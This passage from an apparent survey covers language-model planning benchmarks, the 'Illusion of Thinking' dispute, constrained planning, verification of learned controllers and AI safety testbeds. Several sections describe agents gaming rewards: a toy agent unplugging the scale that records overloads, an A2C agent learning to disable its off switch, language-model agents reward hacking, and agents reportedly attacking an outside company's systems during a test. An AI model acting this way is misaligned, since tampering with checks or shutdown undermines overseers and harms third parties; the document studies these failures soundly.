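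The gap measures how much a model's performance depends on familiar names. Some of this dependence may come from recalling published solutions, but meaningful names also help a model that works out the moves, just as a person would find it harder to stack blocks if the rules were written in terms of feasting. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorised the answers. A model that has memorised them may also show only a small gap, if it can match the renamed puzzle to the original.

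### Scores up to 2026

The PlanBench problems have at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used up to 477 blocks, with some plans longer than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with VAL, a program that runs a plan step by step against the action model. The table shows how many problems each system solved, first with the usual names and then in disguise:

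| System | Blocks World (45) | Transport (45) | All eight domains (360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 3 | 16 / 9 | 157 / 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 / 12 | 27 / 21 | 205 / 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 / 39 | 30 / 28 | 233 / 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 / 31 | 30 / 34 | 245 / 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 29 / 29 | 33 / 33 | 234 / 234 |

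DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 percent fewer problems when they were disguised, GPT-5 26 percent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6 percent fewer. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocks World problems with the disguise than without it, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

Google's models also output their intermediate reasoning, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised Blocks World, Transport, Sokoban and one other domain from their structure alone, but never the remaining four. With the domains disguised, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recall explained its success, the losses should have been mainly in the domains it did not recognise.

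The comparison with planners needs some care because the language models used orders of magnitude more energy than Scorpion Maidu, a general-purpose planner that ran on one processor core with a 30-minute limit. The special-purpose Blocks World programs mentioned earlier handle far larger problems than either the planner or the language models.

In Blocks World, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used a two-step strategy that starts by putting all the blocks on the table. This would break the table limit in Vinzent and colleagues' version, so a well-known solution can reliably fail once someone adds a hazard. None of these 360 problems includes a hazard.

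### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a team at Apple argued that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, have a basic weakness. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave such models four puzzles and increased the size step by step:

- Blocks World
- Tower of Hanoi, where disks move between three pegs and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one
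- Checker Jumping, where two groups of checkers swap sides
- River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The team analysed 25 answers per model and size.

Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The models wrote more intermediate text as the puzzles grew, but wrote less as they neared that size, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Giving the models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping made little difference.

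Their Blocks World is harder than the usual one because it has only three fixed places for stacks, instead of a table with room for every block. In the four-block instance, B starts on A and D starts on C. The goal is a tower in the first of the three places, with D at the bottom, then B, C and A. This takes seven moves, compared with four on an ordinary table, because A and B must first be moved out of the place where D must go.

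Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the results mostly reflected the experimental design. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where models received zero for not solving puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in a revised version, but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

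The objection about output length is weaker. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates ten tokens, or pieces of text, per move. At that rate, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not 13. Most models collapsed before nine disks, however, and the list for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop before they reach the limit, citing one that wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. But cutting an answer short doesn't make the moves already listed illegal, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255.

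Small errors also add up over a long answer. Lawsen calculates that a model which gets 99.99 percent of tokens right has only a 37 percent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. For the 2,550 tokens of the eight-disk solution, the same accuracy gives a chance of about 77 percent, so errors this rare cannot explain the collapse. An accuracy of 99.9 percent would explain it, because the chance falls to about 8 percent. To test whether randomness in the choice of tokens caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues removed it from DeepSeek-R1. The model still collapsed, and in Blocks World it collapsed at 4 blocks instead of 30.

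Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded in a small number of trials. Lawsen concludes that the models understood the solution. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so the puzzles' fame is again a problem. Writing the program and working through the moves test different abilities, since a model can know a method without being able to follow it for hundreds of steps.

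A smaller objection was that the Blocks World instructions called for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. The revised instructions omit this request.

Later models have weakened the broader claim of a fundamental limit. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in an elevator domain. That task is different from most of Apple's puzzles and more repetitive, but the result shows that a language model can produce a long list of valid moves.

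River Crossing comes closest to a safety test because its rule about actors and agents forbids certain states. In one example with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mistakenly reported a violation even though both agents were still on the other bank. The accuracy scores do not separate violations of this rule from other mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning on 73 configurations

The dispute concerned models that were already trained, on data outsiders cannot inspect. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a tiny language model from scratch and examined what it learned. They turned Blocks World with four blocks into a graph with 73 nodes, one per configuration, and connected two nodes if a single move leads from one to the other. Each configuration is a single token, which doesn't show the model how the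 blocks are arranged. Given a start and a goal, the model has to write a path between them.

The model first learned to imitate 50,000 sample paths. Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained this way reproduces how often each move occurs in its training data. For example, if 70 percent of the training paths that pass through configuration X towards a certain goal go next to Y, the model also moves from X to Y 70 percent of the time when given that goal. In the experiment, the model learned many rare moves poorly, even though every legal move appeared in the data at least once.

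The team then continued training with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One, policy gradient, makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a reward. If a correct path earns 1 and any other path earns 0, this is equivalent to imitating the model's own successful attempts. The advantage over plain imitation comes from exploration, which lets the model find correct paths missing from the original data. In Blocks World, the model learned the legal moves better with policy gradient than with imitation.

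However, the model gradually produces fewer alternative paths. On a separate random graph with 100 nodes, it eventually produced only one path for each pair of start and goal, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved more variety but limited how accurate the model could become.

Q-learning depended heavily on the reward. With a reward only for a complete correct path, it failed almost completely on the random graph. It worked when the model earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each illegal step. In theory, the score of a move that does not itself reach the goal then approaches

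- 1 if the move is legal and the goal is reachable afterwards,
- 0 if only one of these holds,
- −1 if neither holds.

With this reward, Q-learning recovered nearly all the legal moves in Blocks World and kept alternative paths available.

In Blocks World, these scores separate legal moves from illegal ones but don't rank moves that bring the goal closer above other legal moves. Every move can be undone, so the goal is reachable from every configuration, and the formula gives every legal move a 1 and every illegal move a 0. With a discount factor below 1, moves that bring the goal closer would score higher. Wang and colleagues' Blocks World experiment measured only how well the model had learned which moves are legal. It used every pair of start and goal for training, so it doesn't show how the model would do on new pairs.

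### Adding a constraint

A safety constraint is a requirement added to the puzzle's rules, and the usual solution may violate it. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 one-sentence constraints for Blocks World and paired each with a suitable problem. Some restrict behaviour, for example by requiring the yellow block to move immediately after the red one or by limiting the height of stacks. Others only change the starting position or the goal, so not all of them are safety constraints.

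In the tests, the language model either wrote the plan itself or translated the problem into a formal language so that a conventional solver could find the plan. Adding a single sentence often halved the success rate of either approach. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, the success rate fell by about 30 percent.

Without constraints, models that planned directly did much worse on the disguised puzzle, Mystery Blocksworld, but translation still worked well. Adding a constraint to it cut translation's success rate by two thirds or more. A solver finds a correct plan for whatever problem it receives, so if the model leaves the constraint out of the translation, the solver cannot detect the omission.

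Huang and colleagues report a single score for correct plans, which does not separate plans that ignore the constraint from plans that follow it but miss the goal. Constraints can also make a problem harder, and a few of theirs make it unsolvable. The drop therefore shows that models perform poorly on constrained problems, but not how often they ignore the constraints.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, do report violations separately. They added constraints to four domains, including Blocks World, where for example a supporting block must be in position before the blocks it supports. They trained models first on correct plans and then by reinforcement learning. A plan with a constraint violation always earned less than one with an inapplicable action, which in turn earned less than one that merely missed the goal. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the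 two models they trained on all four domains, on 50 test problems per domain. The three figures are for the model before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning:

| Domain | Goal reached and constraints met | Constraint violated |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 2% → 70% → 88% | 0% → 2% → 0% |
| Ferry, which carries cars | 0% → 86% → 96% | 0% → 10% → 0% |
| Grippers, a robot that carries objects | 2% → 92% → 98% | 46% → 4% → 2% |
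| Spanner, a worker who tightens nuts | 0% → 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% → 0% |

The untrained model's lack of violations in Blocks World does not show that it is safe, because the checker could not read 90 percent of its plans and another 6 percent contained an inapplicable action. Fan and colleagues make the same point about another model, whose plans mostly failed before the safety check. As with the truck that rarely crashed but made no deliveries, a violation rate is meaningful only alongside a success rate. The trained model also had no violations, but on only 50 problems, a result compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6 percent.

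The model had trained only on problems written in a formal planning language. When the researchers described the same Blocks World problems in ordinary English, its success rate fell from 88 to 74 percent and its violation rate rose from 0 to 8 percent.

The training and test problems came from the same four domains and had the same kinds of constraints, so the results do not show that a model would obey a new kind of constraint. They also give little evidence about the strongest models, because the team compared success rates with GPT-5 Nano, a small model that solved 18 percent of the Blocks World problems and 94 percent of the Grippers problems.

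### From a correct plan to safe conduct

Language models can follow a stated constraint in most of their plans, especially after training on that kind of constraint, but none of these tests supports relying on them to do so. This matters less in a puzzle where every action has one outcome, because a plan then has only one possible run, and a checker such as VAL can examine all of it before it is executed. When Fan and colleagues added a system that checks each plan and requests a new one if it finds an error, their trained model's average success rate across the four domains rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent.

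The check can catch only the problems that its action model covers. Fan and colleagues also had a real robot arm carry out a plan that was valid under the ordinary rules of Blocks World but broke their ordering constraint, and blocks collided. A checker without that constraint would have approved the plan. Similarly, the three-move plan for reversing a tower is valid under the ordinary rules but can fail if blocks sometimes drop. None of the planning tests in this section includes actions that can go wrong, although such actions are central to the safety versions of these puzzles.

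An agent with tools, such as a language model that can run commands on a computer, usually acts before its plan is complete, and the result of one command affects which command it chooses next. It may also depart from a plan that a checker has approved. To make its conduct safe, something has to check each action as the agent takes it, as a shield does.

Preventing a forbidden outcome is much easier in a puzzle than on a computer, because the list of possible actions is short. Huang and colleagues express the constraint "Do not stack block1 on top of block2" by adding a condition to the action "stack". This is enough because Blocks World has no other way to put one block on another. On a computer, an agent that is forbidden to use the delete command can still destroy a file by overwriting it or by writing a program that destroys it.

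## What separates these domains from realistic systems

The proofs and repairs described so far assume that the agent sees the whole state, that the action model is correct and that somebody has written down the failure condition. They also assume that time passes in discrete steps, that nobody else acts, and that the agent cannot change its reward or its test. Realistic systems often violate several of these assumptions at once, but the truck task is simple enough that researchers can break them one at a time.

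The examples below use the small instance from the first section, which has three locations and two packages. The bridge to the last location can bear only one package at a time. The six-action plan overloads the bridge, while carrying each package all the way separately takes ten actions. Another safe plan also takes ten actions. In it, the truck brings both packages to the second location, leaves one there, delivers the other and comes back for the first.

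### A scale that misreads

Suppose the agent learns the truck's load from a scale that sometimes reads one package too few. A policy that unloads until the scale reads 1 and then crosses would be safe with an accurate scale. But this scale can read 1 when the truck holds two packages, and the agent then overloads the bridge. The proof no longer applies because it assumed that the policy's input was the true state. A shield that relies on the same scale would also allow the crossing.

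A policy that uses only the current reading can stay safe by crossing only when the scale reads 0, since the truck then holds at most one package. But this policy delivers a package only when the scale misreads. An agent with a memory does not need the scale, because it can count the packages as it loads them.

A policy with memory is harder to verify. Marzari and colleagues discuss networks that store their memory in a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. A verifier should consider only hidden states that a real history can produce, but standard methods also include others, which can cause false alarms. Working out exactly which hidden states lead to unsafe actions is computationally intractable.

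### A slope that the model leaves out

If the scale works but the road slopes down towards the bridge, a truck standing at the second location may roll onto the bridge. The action model assumes a flat road, but the second location is no longer a safe state for a truck with two packages, and the mistake is deciding to drive there. A shield built from the model allows that drive, and a verifier approves the plan that leaves one package at the second location. Simulated tests don't reveal the problem if the simulator's road is flat too.

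He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, measured how a trained policy performed outside its simulator. Their robot uses a laser scanner to steer around eight cylinders. During training, they limited the average cost of the worst tenth of runs instead of the average over all runs. They then calculated a safety rate, the share of visited states from which the robot would not collide before its next decision, even if its sensor readings were slightly off.

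In simulation, the robot collided in 1.7 percent of runs. In 500 trials with a real robot in a matching room, it collided in 8 percent, yet the safety rate stayed almost the same, at 99.1 and 99.2 percent. He and colleagues mention sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands as reasons for the lower success rate, and they take the steady safety rate as a sign that the robot kept its margins. But the safety rate didn't capture whatever made collisions more frequent. It is based on a simplified model's prediction of the robot's movement only one decision ahead, and the team states that it is not a proof about whole runs. The simulated collision rate comes from only a few start and goal positions, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

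Researchers can also introduce such errors on purpose. *safe-control-gym* (2021) is a collection of control tasks in which an agent balances a pole on a cart or steers a small drone. It can disturb the control signals, the measurements and physical properties such as mass, so that a method has to work with a slightly wrong model.

### Between two decisions

In the puzzle, the truck is either before the bridge or beyond it. Suppose a real truck drives at 10 metres per second, its controller chooses an action once a second, and the bridge is 6 metres long. If the truck is 2 metres before the bridge at one decision, it is 2 metres beyond it at the next. A check run only at these decisions would never detect the truck on the bridge.

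*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) avoids this gap by also enclosing every state the system can pass through between two decisions. But continuous quantities cause a deeper problem. The repair loop for decision trees was certain to end because there were only finitely many states. In general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, no program can always decide whether a failed state is reachable. Verifiers therefore calculate a set somewhat larger than the true set of reachable states, which can cause false alarms, as in policy predicate abstraction.

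Kresse and colleagues' repair method looks for faults in much the same way as the planning work. When the enclosing set touches a failure, the method searches backwards for a point where another action would still have avoided the failure, and changes the controller only in the small regions of the state space involved. It can also collect the unsafe states it finds. In a task where a car must not hit the car ahead, collecting them reduced the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. With the exact set of unsafe states supplied in advance, the method took 3 seconds.

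In another driving task, a controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. Changing its action in 39 regions took 42 seconds and made a proof possible. The simulated runs almost never visited several of these regions, so the original controller may have been safe or may have had rare failures that the runs missed. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few dimensions and call larger ones the most important remaining challenge.

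A verifier can run out of memory even on a very simple continuous system. *VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) verified decision trees that balance a pole on a cart, then retrained them from regions that led to a failure. This raised the average length of the proofs from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, but no proof reached the intended 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The retrained trees also performed worse in ordinary runs. The method worked better for a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. With starting points from the verifier, 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof that the car always gets out within 200 steps, compared with 46 without them. The Blocks World proofs, by contrast, cover runs of any length.

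### A second truck

Suppose a second truck uses the same bridge. Each driver follows a policy of never carrying more than one package across, and a verifier has proved each policy safe for a truck alone on the road. If both trucks cross at the same time, the bridge holds two packages and fails, so proving each policy safe separately does not prove that the trucks are safe together.

Marzari and colleagues count a team as failing when at least one member fails, so that a verifier can check each member separately. They also ask when separate checks are enough. Separate checks would miss the overload here, because each truck obeys the limit on its own and only the two together exceed it.

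If a verifier treats the second truck as non-determinism, as it does a slipping block, and that truck may enter the bridge with a package at any moment, no crossing with a package is safe. Modelling both trucks together solves this if the second truck's policy is known, but for a human driver there is no policy to put into the model. Modelling both also increases the number of states, from 48 to 225 in this small example, because the model must record two truck positions and each package can be in either truck.

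### Harm outside the failure condition

In the earlier example of a single truck on a flat road, a cycle path crosses the road at the second location, and a package left there blocks it. One of the two safe plans leaves a package on the path. Both plans take ten actions and earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that keeps the path clear. A proof of safety, which concerns only the bridge, would still be correct for either plan.

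A modeller who thinks of the cycle path can add it to the failure condition. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes listing all such constraints as too laborious and fragile, and favours a general rule against side effects. Most existing proposals penalise any difference from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Such a penalty would treat the deliveries themselves as side effects. The agent might therefore never send the truck out, or might deliver the packages, collect its reward and then take them back.

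Another option is to penalise only changes that the agent cannot undo. This rule would allow the deliveries, but it would also allow leaving the package on the cycle path, because the truck can pick it up later.

### Unplugging the scale

The last assumption is that the agent cannot interfere with its reward or its test. Suppose the agent loses 1 point whenever the scale records an overloaded crossing, but it can also unplug the scale. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for completing the delivery, the ten-action plan is worth 0.39. Unplugging the scale and taking both packages across requires seven actions and is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so an agent that learns from this reward unplugs the scale.

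If a truck overloads the bridge on every run but the scale shows a load within the limit, a test that counts recorded failures finds none. A verifier would still find the failure if the failure condition refers to the true load, but it would prove the policy safe if the condition refers to the scale reading.

### Eight small worlds

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built the best-known collection of tests in which the reward leaves something out. Each test uses a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers wanted. The reward and the performance function differ in the first four problems below and are the same in the last four.

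| Problem | What the agent encounters |
|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | A tile that stops it half the time, and a button that disables the tile |
| Side effects | A box in the way that it can push into a corner for good |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut that costs 30 points only when a supervisor is present |
| Reward gaming | A racetrack that rewards moving back and forth, or a bucket that makes dry tomatoes look watered |
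| Self-modification | A flask of whisky, worth 5 points, that makes most later actions random |
| Distributional shift | A lake of lava whose edge moves after training |
| Adversaries | Two boxes, one with a reward that a friend, an enemy or chance has placed |
| Safe exploration | An island where the robot breaks if it ever touches the water, even during training |

The collection covers several of the assumptions in the truck examples. The bucket changes what the agent observes, and therefore its reward, much as unplugging the scale does. When the lava moves, what the agent learned in training is no longer correct. The friend and the enemy are other agents. Formal verification is missing because the team found it hard to turn into a grid problem.

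The team trained two learning programs, Rainbow and A2C, on each problem for a million steps. Rainbow extends deep Q-learning, while A2C adjusts its policy directly. With some tuning, both became good at earning the visible reward. DeepMind (2017) reports that both programs made irreversible changes in the side-effects problem and did badly when the lava had moved. In the interruption problem, A2C learned to press the button that disables the off switch, while Rainbow went straight to the goal.

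The visible reward favours pressing the button. An agent receives 50 points at the goal and loses 1 per step, for up to 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), which uses the same layout, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour by the button takes 12. The direct route is worth 42 points without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −29, while the detour is always worth 38. Rainbow behaved as the designers wanted, but neither program had any mechanism for respecting an off switch, so Rainbow's result is no reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere.

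Each hidden performance function is also specific to its own grid. In the side-effects problem, the designers knew that the box mattered and wrote a penalty for it. They hid this penalty from the agent, but they still had to think of the harm in advance.

### Side effects that spread

The side-effects grid has one box, and the agent does the damage as soon as it pushes the box. Consequences are harder to foresee in SafeLife. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) places an agent on a board that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) lists three tasks for the agent: crossing the board, removing unwanted cells and creating new patterns in marked places.

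In SafeLife, damage can spread or heal after the agent acts. A square of four living cells is stable because each cell has three living neighbours. If the agent removes one cell and moves away, the empty place has three living neighbours and comes back to life. If it removes two, the other two have only one neighbour each and die in the next step. In Blocks World, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the agent caused any difference from the starting state. On a SafeLife board where the patterns move by themselves, the agent's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

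A method that works on the small grids may need changes before it can run on SafeLife. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) examines a method that penalises the agent for reducing its own ability to pursue other goals. The earlier version generated these goals at random, but on SafeLife's much larger boards, learning how well the agent could achieve them would take an extreme amount of experience. The 2020 version uses a single additional goal instead.

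### From grids to moving robots

Other testbeds replace the grid with simulated physics. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, in which a point, car or dog robot moves towards a goal on a flat surface and has to avoid unsafe areas. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach. Its tasks include reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing an object, with adjustable difficulty, according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Some tasks involve several agents.

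Agents in Safety-Gymnasium receive a cost for each violation, so a designer has still defined the harm and the agent can observe it. Unlike most of the planning studies, the benchmark also tests whether an agent stays safe during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses the benchmark to test a safety filter, which acts as a shield. Its main theorem is that training with a suitable filter leads in the long run to the same task performance as training under strict safety constraints.

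Among newer benchmarks, *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) turns practical planning problems from operations research into learning tasks with explicit costs, which brings it closer to the transport puzzles. *CRAX* (2026) is designed to make safety benchmarks run faster.

| Testbed | Assumptions it relaxes | Assumptions it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | The reward covers all harm; in single problems also a fixed map, no other agents and an agent that cannot change itself | Discrete steps, designers who know the harm |
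| SafeLife | The board changes only when the agent acts | Discrete steps, fixed rules |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Discrete positions; in some tasks, no other agents | Costs defined in advance |
| safe-control-gym | Exact measurements and a correct physical model | Constraints defined in advance |

None of these testbeds relaxes every assumption. A method could do well on all four and still fail when two difficulties occur together, for example if two trucks share a bridge whose scale gives wrong readings.

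### Language models on the old grids

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on the 2017 grids, which it describes to them in text. Without any training on the task, leading models often earned a high visible reward but did badly on the hidden measure. They scored well on the hidden measure in the interruption problem, but only because they misunderstood the environment. Further reinforcement learning did not help models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models quickly settled on a strategy that earned some reward, before they ever encountered the safe one.

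Gallego gave language models a one-bit warning whenever an action was dangerous, without explaining why. After every three attempts, the model wrote itself new rules based on the warnings. In the side-effects grid, agents that reflected on reward alone usually earned 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones, because they pushed the box into the corner. Agents that received warnings usually took the detour and earned 43 on both measures.

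Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe, but the results are mixed. In the absent-supervisor grid, Gemini 3 Flash's typical hidden score rose from 17 to 41 when it reflected on reward alone. On the racetrack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical hidden score fell from 20 to −10, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it was not gaining reward at the expense of safety. Each result comes from only three repetitions.

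The warnings depend on the hidden performance function, so the experiment assumes that somebody or something can recognise harm when it occurs. Gallego argues that recognising harm is easier than writing a rule against it. A passer-by could point out that a package is blocking the cycle path without having foreseen it. But a warning comes only after the harm, and only if somebody is watching the right place.

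Testers may miss what an agent does outside the environment they prepared. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on agents that had attacked an outside company's systems during a test. A failure condition can refer only to variables in the model. If the model covers only the test environment, no failure condition can describe damage to another company's computers, and a proof about that environment would not have ruled out the damage.

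### Beluga as a middle case

The Beluga domain comes from a real logistics problem at Airbus, which uses its Beluga aircraft to carry large aircraft parts between its sites. Putrich and colleagues call their domain an abstract version of this problem but do not list what it keeps and drops.

Part of the difference comes from the modelling format, which requires every quantity to be a whole number within fixed limits and every action to have stated conditions and a known probability for each outcome. The policy has access to the complete state. Such a model can represent limits on space and on the order in which parts move. It can represent a part that is missing from the records, or a worker who moves something for their own reasons, only if the modeller adds variables or chance events for them.

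Although the Beluga domain is linked to industry, its three instances are the smallest in Putrich and colleagues' collection. The three Beluga policies that Cascioli and colleagues repaired are provably safe only in the abstract version of the domain. To find out whether the proofs apply to Airbus's actual operations, researchers would have to compare the model with those operations, for example by checking whether recorded deliveries ever include a step that is impossible in the model.

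### Does the best method stay the best?

The ranking of methods on a puzzle might carry over to a realistic system even if no guarantee does. To find out, researchers would have to run the same methods on a small discrete task and a harder one, then compare the rankings. None of the puzzle, grid and robot studies described so far does this for a broad set of methods, so they offer little direct evidence either way.

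Gallego's experiments come closest to realistic systems. Besides the grids, they include five written scenarios, such as a database migration and a compliance review. As in the grids, the agents that received warnings learned to avoid the danger, here within two rounds. However, Gallego gave the scenarios the same hazards as the grids, so they test a change of setting more than an increase in difficulty. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* names transfer to agents that use tools or write code as an important next step.

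The ranking of methods can also change within a single task, depending on the measure. In He and colleagues' simulation, RCPO had the lowest average cost, 1.17 compared with 1.52 for their own method. But their method had a lower collision rate, 1.7 percent compared with 4 percent, and a higher safety rate. They conclude that verification can reveal risks that average cost alone doesn't show.

Their safety rate has the same weakness. It is an average over all visited states, so a long, uneventful drive can outweigh the few moments before a crash. TD3, a standard method with no safety constraint, collided in 15 percent of runs, almost four times as often as RCPO, yet it had a higher safety rate, 98.4 percent compared with 97.4.

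König and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared six policies for balancing a pole. All six earned almost the maximum reward, but the verifier could verify one of them for only 27 steps. Another failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, too few for ordinary testing to detect. Researchers therefore have to decide which measure to base a ranking on before asking whether that ranking carries over to harder tasks.

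### A minimum requirement

Leike and colleagues defend their grids as "minimal safety checks", arguing that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple environment is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one, where testing is also much harder. The same defence applies to Blocks World and the truck. If a method cannot keep a truck off an overloaded bridge when it has the complete rules and an exact reading of the load, there is little reason to trust it when the scale is faulty.

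Part of this argument follows from logic, because an agent that sees the true load can always ignore some of what it sees and act as it would with the faulty scale. The best policy with full information is therefore at least as safe as the best one without it. But a particular training method may fall well short of the best policy, as happened on the icy two-way roads with a parking action. A failure on a puzzle can also come from a long list of actions, a small network or a badly chosen reward, and the same method might do better on a robot it was designed for. A failed check is therefore a good reason to look for the cause before using the method elsewhere.

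Passing the check is weaker evidence, because a puzzle leaves out most of what can go wrong. But leaving things out also makes a controlled test useful. If a policy is safe on the flat road and fails on the sloping one, the slope is the cause, since nothing else has changed. When He and colleagues moved their robot from the simulator to the laboratory, sensor noise and delays appeared at the same time. The 500 trials show how often the robot collided, but not how much the noise and the delays each contributed. Adding only the delay to the simulation would be one way to find out.
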